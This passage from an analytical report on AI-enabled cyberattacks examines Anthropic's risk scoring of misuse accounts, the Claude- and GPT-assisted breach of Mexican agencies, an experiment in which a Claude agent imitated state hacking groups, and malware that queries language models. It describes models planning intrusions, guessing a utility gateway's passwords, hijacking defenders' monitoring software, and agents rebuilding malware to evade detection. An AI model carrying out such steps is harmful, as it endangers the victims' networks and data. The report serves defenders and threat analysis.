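Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the score zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, but Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve attention. They give two examples that multiplication would miss. In one, an inexperienced user who means no harm experiments with a coding agent and ends up with an exploit that can spread by itself. In the other, someone deliberately develops working malware, but Anthropic has no evidence that anyone has used it.

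The table below uses invented numbers to score these two cases and a third, an intruder. The last column is the product of the three components, each divided by its maximum. The intruder's score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, or 24 out of 100.

| Invented account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with an accidental exploit | 0 | 28 | 18 | 46 | 0 |
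| Malware developer with no known victim | 28 | 21 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Intruder in a live network | 21 | 28 | 15 | 64 | 24 |

Addition keeps the first two accounts visible, but it gives them almost the same score, so the totals alone don't show that only one of the two users meant harm. Guru and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

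ARiES doesn't measure uplift either, though the study sometimes treats it as if it did. The Vulnerability component comes closest, because it concerns what the model could contribute. But no component compares this with what the attacker could have done without AI. The Threat component may even move the score in the opposite direction from uplift, because it gives skilled attackers extra points although they probably need the model less. An expert could therefore score higher than a novice who received the same help.

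### Skill, breadth and lateral movement

An account's ARiES risk score was only weakly correlated with the attacker's skill and number of techniques, which security analysts often use to judge attackers. Skill is part of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before comparing the two. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, which means it accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the risk score and accounts for about 7%. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques, which is more than GTG-1002 used.

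Skilled attackers didn't use Claude for many more techniques than unskilled ones. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the least skilled averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

The correlations may be weak partly because skill and the number of techniques are hard to measure. Claude graded skill only from prompts and tool use, so an expert who asks for something simple may look like a beginner. Random errors of this kind push a correlation toward zero. The technique count has a similar problem because it leaves out whatever the attacker did without Claude. The correlations are good evidence that analysts can't predict Anthropic's score from these two measures, but weaker evidence that skill matters little in real attacks.

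As a check, Guru and colleagues dropped skill from the score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the rankings with and without skill had a correlation of 0.96 across all 832 accounts. So the skill grade didn't put those six at the top, but this isn't a severe test, because removing one component from a sum of many usually changes the order little.

About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code. Accounts that used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This is odd, because the risk score gives extra points for the API and agentic tools. Perhaps those points are few, or chat-only accounts scored more points on other criteria.

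What did set accounts apart was lateral movement. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted the score as well. Five other behaviors were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group:

- using remote services such as SSH (T1021);
- logging in with valid local accounts (T1078.003);
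- dumping credentials from an operating system (T1003);
- packing stolen data into archives (T1560);
- installing web shells, which are scripts that let an attacker control a web server remotely (T1505.003).

The pattern is plausible because attackers mostly do these things after they have broken in, and someone who has a model work inside a victim's network is closer to causing harm than someone who asks it to improve a script. But a gap of about ten points on a 100-point scale is modest, and the scoring may have produced some of it. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If this means that the techniques add points, accounts that use them will score higher by definition.

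The highest-risk group may also be very small. According to Verizon, less than 1% of its 793 accounts were rated High or Critical, or seven at most. Guru and colleagues don't define their highest-risk group, but if it consists of those two tiers, a single account could change "three times as common" to "five times".

### The rise in medium-risk accounts

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher was about 33% in the first half of the study period and 56% in the second. If each half had about 400 accounts, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than seven percentage points, so the scores almost certainly rose, though the reason is less clear.

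Since so few accounts rated High or Critical, nearly all of the increase must be in the Medium tier. The study doesn't give the cutoffs between tiers or the average score for each half. If many accounts in the first half were just below the Medium cutoff, a general rise of a few points could have moved a large share across it.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic might have caught serious accounts that it would have missed earlier, or found more evidence against the same kinds of accounts and so scored them higher. The models also changed during the year. A more capable model can help more with a harmful request, which could raise the Vulnerability component even if attackers asked for the same things as before. That would be a real increase in risk, but it wouldn't mean that attackers had become more ambitious.

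The techniques offer a partial check because they don't depend on the score. Between the two halves, occurrences of Account Discovery (T1087) rose 8.9% and Automated Exfiltration (T1020) rose 6.2%, while Develop Capabilities fell 12% and Phishing fell 8.6%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that attackers are using AI later in their attacks. The changes fit that interpretation, but they are small. If 8.9% is a relative change, 100 occurrences would become 109, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether the two halves had the same number of accounts. The most common techniques stayed much the same, and the median number per account was 16 in both halves.

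Guru and colleagues also reason that someone who uses Account Discovery must already be inside a network. This holds for an agent listing the accounts on a victim's system, but a request for malware that would list accounts could get the same ID, and the person making that request may not be inside a network.

The trend will be hard to extend using a later version of ATT&CK, because MITRE has since split Defense Evasion, the largest tactic in Anthropic's data, in two. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* already uses the new scheme, and maps more entries to Stealth, one of the two replacements, than to any other tactic.

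The 84.4% figure for Defense Evasion can't simply be divided between the two new tactics, because some accounts would presumably count under both. In Anthropic's data, 64.7% of accounts obfuscated files or information and 54.9% impaired defenses. These shares add up to 119.6%, so at least 19.6% of accounts did both. Anthropic could redo the count from its records, but outsiders can't do it from the published percentages.

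### Behavior without an ID

Guru and colleagues name three kinds of behavior that had no ATT&CK ID as of June 2026: a model orchestrating a whole attack autonomously, deciding in real time where to go next, and carrying out steps without human intervention. They think these behaviors determine how fast and how widely the most dangerous attackers can operate. They expect that as more attackers use AI inside networks, lateral movement will become a less useful warning sign and the scaffolding around the model will matter more.

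Anthropic's main evidence is GTG-1002, which received the maximum risk score even though its techniques were comparable to those of many medium-risk accounts. The case supports Anthropic's point, but it can't show how common such attackers are.

The 13,873 observations can't show this either, because the researchers extracted only behavior that ATT&CK lists, and orchestration had no ID. The study doesn't report how many of the 832 accounts had built scaffolding that let Claude link several stages of an attack. The 80% share for Claude Code doesn't measure this, because many people use that tool just to write programs. GTG-1002 may have been almost the only one to do this, or dozens of less successful accounts may have tried something similar.

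To find out, someone would have to define orchestration and then reexamine the conversations and tool calls. Anthropic may be able to do this. It says it is developing ways to detect autonomous execution over many steps, model-directed movement between systems, and attacks that use tools through MCP servers. It is also discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could include such behavior.

### Verizon's reading of the data

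Verizon examined whether attackers were using AI for techniques that are rare in practice. For each technique in Anthropic's data, it counted the malicious programs and hacking tools listed in ATT&CK that already perform it. The median was 55. Less than 2.5% of the 9,897 observations in this analysis involved a technique with one known example or none. These techniques included tampering with UEFI, the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads, and an unusual form of process injection.

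Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. Organizations would need to respond faster but wouldn't have to reinvent their defenses. Verizon warned that this assessment might be out of date by the time the report appeared. The data end in early 2026.

The measure can detect rare techniques but not new ways of carrying out common ones. If a model invented a new way to disguise a file, the analyst would map it to Obfuscated Files or Information, which many known programs already use, and it would count as routine. Verizon similarly notes that "rare" here means rare within ATT&CK. Verizon's finding is good evidence that few of these accounts used exotic techniques, but it doesn't rule out new procedures.

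Verizon also compared AI-assisted ways of breaking in with the breaches in its own records. Of 837 observations related to initial access, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Yet attackers got in through phishing in 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Verizon suggests that AI may help inexperienced groups write convincingly in a foreign language without making their emails more successful.

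Comparing Anthropic's data with Verizon's breach records is useful because it sets what attackers asked for beside what happened to victims. But phishing's share of breaches doesn't measure its success rate, since the share could stay the same if phishing and other attacks all became more successful together. Verizon's records also cover October 2024 to November 2025, so they overlap with Anthropic's data for only about nine months, and they leave out fraud against individuals.

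Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route. In Anthropic's data, exploiting vulnerabilities made up 32% of the ways of breaking in for which attackers used Claude. The similarity means little, because only the first figure is a share of breaches. Verizon calls the 32% figure concerning because exploitation is growing, but the figure doesn't show that AI caused the growth.

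Verizon largely agrees with Anthropic about orchestration. It sees the real sophistication in what attackers do beyond the individual techniques, such as linking several stages of an attack or letting an agent make decisions about targets. Mike Wilkes made much the same point about GTG-1002.

### What a model provider can see

Anthropic and a victim's investigators can each have a correct but partial list of an attacker's techniques. Suppose a criminal asks Claude for a program that copies saved passwords and hides from antivirus software, then buys a stolen login to a hospital's network and runs the program there. Anthropic could map the request to malware development, obfuscation and data theft, but it would not know about the hospital or whether the program worked. The hospital's investigators could find the stolen login and the program, but probably no evidence that Claude wrote it.

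Anthropic sees much more when Claude acts as an agent, because the results of each command go back to the model. For GTG-1002, it could follow the attack through the victims' systems. When an account uses Claude inside a live network, Anthropic can see the harm and score it, but it may have to guess at the consequences when an account uses its malware elsewhere. Some of the gap in risk scores between hands-on attackers and the rest could therefore reflect how much Anthropic knew about them.

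The sample has other gaps because it includes only people whom Anthropic caught. Attackers who hid their purpose well are probably underrepresented. Misuse spread over many requests is also harder for Anthropic to notice among business customers with zero-retention arrangements, under which it doesn't keep their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new system, in public beta, that is meant to help these customers find such misuse while the data stay in their own cloud.

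Still, the 832 accounts are a better guide to everyday misuse than the cases AI companies usually publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, says the cases it collects "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity the company has found. The accounts in the June study only needed enough detail to be mapped.

Only AI companies could have assembled such a dataset. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* argues that security teams who dismiss AI vendors' threat reports as hype will miss evidence that only model providers have. That is a good reason to use the study, but it also means that outsiders can't check its summaries, mapping or scores against the original conversations.

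Providers may also see less of what attackers do in the future. Cardiet and colleagues expect that, as providers get better at stopping misuse, some attackers will switch to open models they can run themselves, unmonitored. Their company has an interest in this argument, since it sells a way to detect intruders without the provider's help, but the reasoning is sound. If a later edition of Anthropic's study found fewer high-risk accounts, that could mean attackers had given up or had moved to a model that nobody monitors.

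## The Mexican government breach and what techniques reveal about an attacker's skill

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker broke into several Mexican government agencies using Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* reports that researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli company, discovered the breach because the attacker had left logs of conversations with Claude accessible online. Outside investigators could therefore read the conversations, which only Anthropic could do in the GTG-1002 case.

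The Mexican government breach is a useful test of whether a list of techniques shows how skilled an attacker is. Claude wrote all 17,000 lines of the attacker's main tool. A tool of that size would once have suggested an experienced programmer or a team.

### Nine or ten agencies

Gambit published a blog post about the breach on February 24 and a technical report on April 10. In March, Paganini's *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (2026) reported that the attackers had compromised ten agencies and a financial institution and taken more than 150 GB of data. Accounts written after the technical report put the number of agencies at nine but disagree about who was responsible. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator with financial motives, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds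 of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* describes "a small group of individuals".

According to Gambit, the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so many of these records must belong to companies or dead people, or be duplicates. The tax authority and the national electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media.

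Still, there is more independent evidence for this breach than for GTG-1002. Trend Micro, a security company, had already been tracking the same attackers under the name SHADOW-AETHER-040 and confirmed the match using published indicators of compromise.

### What each model did

Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, helped Gambit investigate the attack on one of the victims, a water utility. Dragos analyzed more than 350 files from the operation, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude planned the intrusions and built and deployed the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote structured reports in Spanish.

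Claude's main tool was a Python program with 49 modules for use inside a compromised network. The modules all used publicly known methods for tasks such as collecting credentials, searching databases and moving to other machines. When something failed, Claude revised the code, often within hours. Claude also built a system for controlling compromised machines remotely, and took it from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

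GPT did more than "processing data" suggests. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* quotes Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, who told Bloomberg that ChatGPT produced thousands of reports "telling the human operator exactly which internal targets to attack next". If the operator usually followed this advice, GPT made many of the decisions without running any commands on a victim's system.

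The operator was nevertheless closely involved. Paganini reports more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code over about a month, or roughly 100 per agency. Anthropic estimated that GTG-1002's human operators made four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Many prompts are trivial and the two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that this operator supervised Claude more closely than GTG-1002's did.

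Expert Insights reports that AI-assisted workflows generated about 75% of the commands run remotely on victims' systems. Like Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% for GTG-1002, this is a share of actions, and a command could count as AI-assisted even if the operator had asked for exactly that command.

### The attempt on the water utility

In January 2026 the attacker compromised the office network of the Monterrey metropolitan area's water and drainage utility and asked Claude to survey the network. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the office network and the systems that control physical equipment. Although the attacker hadn't told Claude anything about industrial systems, Claude recognized that the gateway might lead to them and rated it a valuable target.

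The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and made an automated login attempt. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

Dragos concludes that AI can make industrial systems more visible to attackers who have no plan to target them, but it doesn't think current models give attackers new capabilities against those systems. This is a fairly restrained conclusion from a company that sells protection for industrial systems, and the failed login supports it.

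### How skilled was the operator?

Two findings suggest limited skill. The operator left the conversation logs online, which was a serious lapse, and Dragos saw no sign that the operator had meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. These findings don't establish that Claude turned a beginner into someone who could steal from a government.

Neither finding is strong evidence for that, though. Skilled criminals also make careless mistakes, and someone can be good at breaking into office networks without knowing anything about water pumps. An operator who lets Claude do the research has few chances to show what they know.

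Other findings are consistent with considerable skill. The operator kept the campaign going for weeks against several agencies and used models from two companies for different tasks. If AI-assisted workflows accounted for 75% of remote commands, the operator may have written the other 25% without AI. But Claude could have suggested how to divide the tasks between the models, and some of the other commands may have come from ordinary scripts.

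The operator could therefore have been a novice or an experienced intruder who wanted to work faster. The material Gambit recovered shows what the operator asked for, which is more than investigators usually have. To learn what the operator could do alone, investigators would need something like an earlier break-in by the same person without AI, but Dragos found no overlap with any attacker it had tracked before.

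### MITRE's entry for the breach

Version 20 of ATT&CK includes the breach as campaign C0064, *AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, a name taken from Gambit's technical report. MITRE cites the campaign as an example under Tool (T1588.002) in MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), and writes that "the adversary utilized publicly available tools", including the vulnerability scanner Vulmap.

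This description mentions AI only in the campaign's name, which is reasonable because anyone can download a free scanner. The same page lists a similar example for GTG-1002, which also doesn't mention Claude. Using public tools doesn't show how skilled an operator is, either. The page also lists APT29, a Russian state espionage group, and Sandworm, which Russian military intelligence runs, as users of such tools.

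MITRE also cautions on its ATT&CK campaigns page that each entry covers only techniques that have been publicly reported. A short or simple list may therefore mean that investigators published little.

The table below is an illustrative mapping of the more unusual parts of the case, based on Dragos' account of the water utility. It is separate from MITRE's entry and leaves out the AI-related techniques that MITRE added in version 20.

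| Action | Technique | What the ID leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets access to Claude and GPT | T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence | Which model did which job |
| Claude writes the 49-module program | T1587.001 Malware | Whether the attacker could have written it |
| Claude surveys the office network | T1046 Network Service Discovery | Whether a person or a model ran the survey |
| Claude recognizes the gateway as a route to the control systems | No close match | The whole step |
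| Claude tries a list of passwords | T1110 Brute Force | Who chose the target, and that the attempt failed |

Even the last row is debatable. Dragos calls the attempt a password spray, but ATT&CK's Password Spraying sub-technique (T1110.003) covers trying a few common passwords on many accounts. This login page had a single password, so Password Guessing (T1110.001) may fit better.

The fourth row is the most important for judging skill. An attacker without AI would have had to know what an industrial gateway was or take the time to look it up. Claude supplied that knowledge, which is probably the clearest example of uplift in the case. A mapping would show a network survey followed by a login attempt, the same as it would for an intruder who had worked in water plants for 20 years.

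### From techniques to skill

Inferring an attacker's skill from their techniques used to be more reasonable because custom tools were hard to make. Most attackers could run a public scanner, but only some could write a large program for use inside a network, so an attacker with custom tools had probably learned to program or paid someone who could. The inference was never perfect, since criminals also buy and steal each other's tools.

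Suppose two attackers each have Claude write the same malware in two days. One is a veteran who would have needed three weeks to write it, so the uplift is about 19 days of saved work. The other could never have written it, so the uplift is the whole program. Both correctly get the ID for developing malware, T1587.001, because the ID records what the attackers made.

ATT&CK isn't meant to record skill, but STIX, a format that security teams use to exchange threat intelligence between computers, has an optional "sophistication" field for threat actors. Its suggested values run from "none" through "minimal", "intermediate", "advanced", "expert" and "innovator" to "strategic". Attackers at the minimal level depend on other people's tools, while those at the advanced level can develop their own from publicly known vulnerabilities.

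An analyst who considers only the tools would probably rate the Mexican operator "advanced", but "minimal" might fit if the operator couldn't have written them. STIX defines sophistication as the expertise that an actor "must have to perform the attack", which assumes that the expertise belongs to the attacker. The field takes one value, so an analyst can't enter one level for the operator alone and another for the operator with Claude.

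MITRE's own data would also lack the sophistication field. MITRE distributes ATT&CK in STIX format, but it stores groups as "intrusion sets" and campaigns as "campaigns", and neither type of object has that field. An analyst who wanted to record the operator's skill would have to create a separate threat actor object and explain the evidence in its description.

### How to measure uplift

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic treats uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and looks for differences in speed, scale and depth. For real attacks, the harm without AI is an estimate.

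Controlled experiments can compare how the same people perform with and without a language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports one with 62 Meta employees who volunteered, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 without. Each first attempted a hacking challenge with internet access but no language model, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Neither the novices nor the experts completed significantly more stages of the attack with the model.

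This is weak evidence about AI-assisted attacks today. The model was from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The volunteers consulted a model, whereas the Mexican operator's model could run commands and correct its own code. With only 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Everyone attempted the challenge without the model first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result with the model.

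The design is still useful, especially because it gave volunteers internet access in both rounds. Novices without AI can easily find tutorials and free hacking tools. The Mexican operator, for example, would still have had Vulmap. A study that compared novices using AI with novices using nothing would exaggerate the uplift from AI.

Google DeepMind has proposed a method that doesn't need a group of volunteers. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues judge AI by how far it reduces the resources an attacker needs at each stage. They examined more than 12,000 instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks and derived seven typical attack chains, including phishing and malware. For each chain, they identified bottlenecks, the stages that usually require a lot of resources, and then tested whether models could reduce the resources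 needed.

The reasoning is that saving time on an easy stage changes little. If an attack takes an hour of scanning and a month of tool development, an AI that eliminates the scanning saves only an hour, while one that cuts development to two days saves about four weeks.

Dragos' findings fit this approach well. Dragos estimates that Claude reduced days or weeks of tool development to hours, and finding the gateway also took much less time than usual. The gateway's password remained a bottleneck. These findings are much more informative about uplift than the table of techniques, but the comparison with manual work relies on Dragos' experience of other intrusions and assumes a typical attacker, which the operator may not have been.

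### From techniques to identity

Analysts have also used skill as a clue to who was behind an attack. A long campaign that used custom tools against many victims suggested a government, because few others could afford the staff. Anthropic's September report states that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Its cases include a hacktivist using stolen access to AI services, several financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator. All of them sustained campaigns that until recently would have needed many skilled people.

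These cases show that a lone attacker now sometimes looks like a state, which is enough to make the inference risky. They aren't typical, so they can't show how often this happens. Check Point likewise sees an architecture similar to GTG-1002's in the Mexican breach, but used by a criminal.

Techniques might still identify an attacker if each group had its own habits. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, tested what happens to those habits when an AI agent does the work. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled and usually state-backed groups. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five of them: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China and the Lazarus Group from North Korea. (APT44 is another name for Sandworm.)

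They gave the agent instructions based on each group's ATT&CK page and a set of objectives, then let it attack a simulated network. A second AI agent defended the network and had a 30-minute head start. For each group, the agent attacked two networks, one modeled on a company and one on military and government infrastructure, and faced two defender models on each. That made 20 runs of about six hours each.

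All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and all ten on the military network failed or ended in stalemate. In every run the agent began with the same techniques, scanning (T1595 and T1046) and guessing passwords (T1110), whichever group it was imitating. In eight of the ten company runs, it took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to control other machines, which none of the group profiles had suggested.

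Differences between the groups appeared only later, when the agent was deep inside the company network. For those runs, the researchers calculated precision, the share of observed techniques that ATT&CK lists for the imitated group.

| Imitated group | Observed techniques | Listed for that group | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
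| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with access to a capable model could pass for one of these groups, and that attribution based on techniques is collapsing.

### What the imitation shows

The precision figures are less impressive than they look because ATT&CK's profiles of large groups are long and share many techniques. If a run used 40 techniques, with 28 on the profile of the group being imitated and 26 on another group's, its precision would be 70% for the right group and 65% for the wrong one. An analyst couldn't use those figures to name either group with confidence. The headline figures don't include this comparison. In all 20 runs the agent was imitating a group, so there is no baseline for how many matches arise by chance.

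The researchers also wrote the agent's instructions from the same ATT&CK pages they later used to grade it. This is a fair way to test impersonation, because a real impostor could read those pages too, but it means a high score mainly shows that the agent followed instructions.

The study's main conclusions are that agents can impersonate a specific group and that their attacks are too generic to tell apart. These are in some tension, because a generic attack would hide the attacker's identity but wouldn't successfully frame North Korea. The evidence for generic attacks is stronger, at least for the early stages. Balassone and colleagues themselves write that the agents' operations "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles", because each run used at most about a third of the group's applicable techniques.

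They also acknowledge that some of the similarity may come from using a single attacker model and a single set of scaffolding. In a preliminary check with different scaffolding, they reproduced distinctive behavior for only two of the five groups, APT28 and APT29.

When the agent in the experiment imitated APT28 against the weaker defender, it used 41 techniques on the company network and only nine on the military one. The model and instructions were the same, so its skill hadn't changed. It used more techniques on the company network because it got further there. An analyst who judged attackers by the number of techniques they used would have rated the same agent as much more skilled on the company network. This may partly explain why the number of techniques was such a poor guide to risk among Anthropic's banned accounts.

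### What still identifies an attacker

MITRE already advised against attribution based on techniques alone, so the experiment weakens a method that careful analysts combine with comparisons of malware, servers, targets and working hours. The imitations included no custom malware, no encrypted channels for controlling compromised machines, and no attempt to destroy forensic evidence. Someone investigating a real APT29 intrusion would expect to find at least some of these.

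Anthropic's September report calls sophistication unreliable, but it still links an operation it calls GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. Anthropic could make this attribution because the group had its own families of Windows malware and repeatedly targeted Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones, and because one operator was a Russian speaker with a known online handle.

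AI may also weaken some of this evidence. GTG-20006's agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, so samples of code may become harder to match. Targets and working hours are harder for a model to disguise, because they depend on what the people behind the operation want and when they are awake.

Investigators in Mexico already face this problem. CloudSEK's *Operation Escaneo* describes a later campaign against Mexican institutions and concludes, from overlaps with the earlier breach, that the attacker is "following the same footsteps". That could mean the same person, an associate or an imitator. Unit 42 tracks the later campaign as CL-CRI-1131 and notes that attackers in both cases used several language models to solve technical problems, but two unrelated criminals could easily do that. Unit 42 has more specific evidence within the later campaign, where the same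 internet address appears in compromises from both April and June 2026.

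## Malware and attack frameworks that let a model choose the next step

An ATT&CK software entry lists the techniques that one program performs. The list is useful because programs normally repeat the same behavior, so malware that copied saved passwords from one victim's browser will probably try to do the same on the next victim's computer. But some attackers now use software whose behavior depends partly on a language model's output. A few malicious programs request commands or code from a model while they run. Agent frameworks have models plan and carry out most stages of an attack, so the same software may behave differently in every network.

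### LAMEHUG

LAMEHUG, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, is the first known malware to query a language model as part of its attack. Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-UA) disclosed it in July 2025 in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). The attackers emailed the program to Ukrainian officials from a compromised account, sometimes disguising it as an AI image generator. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), the program's ATT&CK entry, attributes it to the Russian group APT28.

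Once running, LAMEHUG used Hugging Face, a service that hosts AI models, to query an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It asked for one-line Windows commands that would collect information about the computer and copy documents from particular folders. It then ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers' server.

The attackers had already chosen what to steal, so the model decided only how to phrase the commands. Any competent programmer could have written those commands into the malware beforehand, so the uplift was probably small. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* describes LAMEHUG as a "primitive" testbed for future attacks. It may matter mainly as proof that such malware exists. A MITRE researcher told the magazine that, before the LAMEHUG report appeared, he had worried that a talk on the subject would sound like science fiction.

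As of June 2026, MITRE's entry listed 25 techniques and sub-techniques. The table below sorts them by who supplied the commands, as far as MITRE's descriptions show.

| Part of the attack | Source of the commands | MITRE's entries |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and disguise | The malware's authors | T1566.001 Spearphishing Attachment; T1204.002 Malicious File; T1036.005 Match Legitimate Resource Name or Location; T1140 Deobfuscate/Decode Files or Information; T1059.003 Windows Command Shell; T1059.006 Python |
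| Surveying the computer and its network | The model | T1082 System Information Discovery; T1016 System Network Configuration Discovery; T1033 System Owner/User Discovery; T1007 System Service Discovery; T1057 Process Discovery; T1047 Windows Management Instrumentation; T1087.002 Domain Account; T1069.002 Domain Groups; T1482 Domain Trust Discovery |
| Finding and copying documents | The model | T1083 File and Directory Discovery; T1005 Data from Local System; T1119 Automated Collection; T1074.001 Local Data Staging; T1560.001 Archive via Utility |
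| Contacting the model and the attackers' server | The malware's authors | T1102.002 Bidirectional Communication; T1132 Data Encoding; T1071.001 Web Protocols; T1573.002 Asymmetric Cryptography; T1041 Exfiltration Over C2 Channel |

By this count, 14 of the 25 entries depended on commands that the model wrote. The list is still fairly reliable because LAMEHUG kept requesting the same kinds of things, but techniques that describe a goal are safer predictions than techniques that describe a means. Suppose LAMEHUG infects two computers and requests a command that describes the hardware. For the first computer, the model writes a command that uses Windows Management Instrumentation, a built-in administration system, and for the second it writes a simpler command that doesn't. System Information Discovery (T1082) applies to both infections, but Windows Management Instrumentation (T1047) applies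 only to the first. A defender who relied on T1047 to catch LAMEHUG would miss the second infection.

### Where the model fits in the catalogues

MITRE classifies LAMEHUG's queries to the model as Bidirectional Communication (T1102.002), a technique in which an attacker sends commands to malware and receives its output through a legitimate web service. For example, an attacker might post instructions on a social network for the malware to read. The classification is correct in that LAMEHUG exchanged messages with a legitimate web service, but it also suggests that an attacker was issuing commands through that service, when the model was writing them.

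The descriptions of the other techniques don't fully clear this up. Under System Information Discovery (T1082), MITRE describes commands "returned from C2", meaning the attackers' command-and-control server, but elsewhere in the same entry it says they come from the model on Hugging Face. An analyst who read only the T1082 description would think LAMEHUG was ordinary remote-controlled malware.

ATLAS has a closer match, MITRE's *Generate Malicious Commands* (AML.T0102), which covers attackers who use a language model to turn plain-language requests into commands and gives LAMEHUG as its example. According to the entry, such commands may be harder to detect because their signature keeps changing, and requests to a model can blend in with normal traffic. Unlike the 25 ATT&CK IDs, the ATLAS ID shows that a model wrote the commands. But it doesn't show what they did, so an analyst needs both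 catalogues to describe LAMEHUG.

Defenders can't yet do much with the ATLAS ID because D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of countermeasures, doesn't link it to any files, processes or network traffic they could inspect.

The warning about signatures only partly applies to LAMEHUG. A rule that looks for one exact command would miss a reworded version. But LAMEHUG always had to contact a model, and MITRE's entry lists a single folder where it gathered stolen files. A company whose office computers have no reason to use Hugging Face could treat any connection to it as suspicious.

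### PROMPTFLUX

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), from the company's threat intelligence group, described a shift toward malware that changes its behavior while it runs. One example, PROMPTFLUX, has a module called "Thinking Robot" that periodically requests new code for evading antivirus software from Google's Gemini model, so that the program can modify itself.

PROMPTFLUX seems to have been an experiment. Google found that its developers had disabled unfinished features and limited how often it could call Gemini, and that the samples showed no ability to compromise a victim's device or network. Google also disabled the assets behind it. Like PromptLock, a ransomware prototype that has a model write its scripts, PROMPTFLUX is evidence of what such malware might do but has no known victims.

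MITRE does not appear to have given PROMPTFLUX a software entry, which would be consistent with its preference for behavior seen in real attacks. Mapping it would not be hard, since malware that rewrites its own code is much older than language models and ATT&CK has a sub-technique for it, Polymorphic Code (T1027.014). The ATLAS technique AML.T0102 fits more loosely because it is about commands, while PROMPTFLUX requests code to disguise itself.

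An ATT&CK entry for PROMPTFLUX could remain accurate for years even if no two copies of the program looked alike. The entry would record that the program rewrites itself, and that behavior is stable. Each copy's signature goes out of date, but ATT&CK never tried to record signatures.

PROMPTFLUX and LAMEHUG both depend on models run by other companies, which is a weakness for the attacker. PROMPTFLUX contained a hard-coded Gemini API key, which Google could revoke if it found it. LAMEHUG would have stopped collecting documents if Hugging Face had refused its requests.

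### Malware that agents rebuild

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to APT29, has used AI to change its malware in real attacks. The model ran outside the malware. AI agents checked whether security products detected the operation's programs, then modified and rebuilt any detected program until the products no longer detected it. The agents then put the new version on disposable servers for victims' devices to download. The human operator stepped in mainly to revise the agents' instructions.

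Anthropic identified more than 20 organizations targeted in the campaign, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator stole mail from at least eight organizations and copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. Some of its Windows malware tried to freeze security updates on the victim's computer, which might have kept new detection rules from reaching it.

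ATT&CK also has an ID for the rebuilding, Indicator Removal from Tools (T1027.005), which covers attackers who learn that a defender has detected a tool and change it to avoid detection. The definition applies equally to a programmer who spends a week on the change and an agent that may need far less time.

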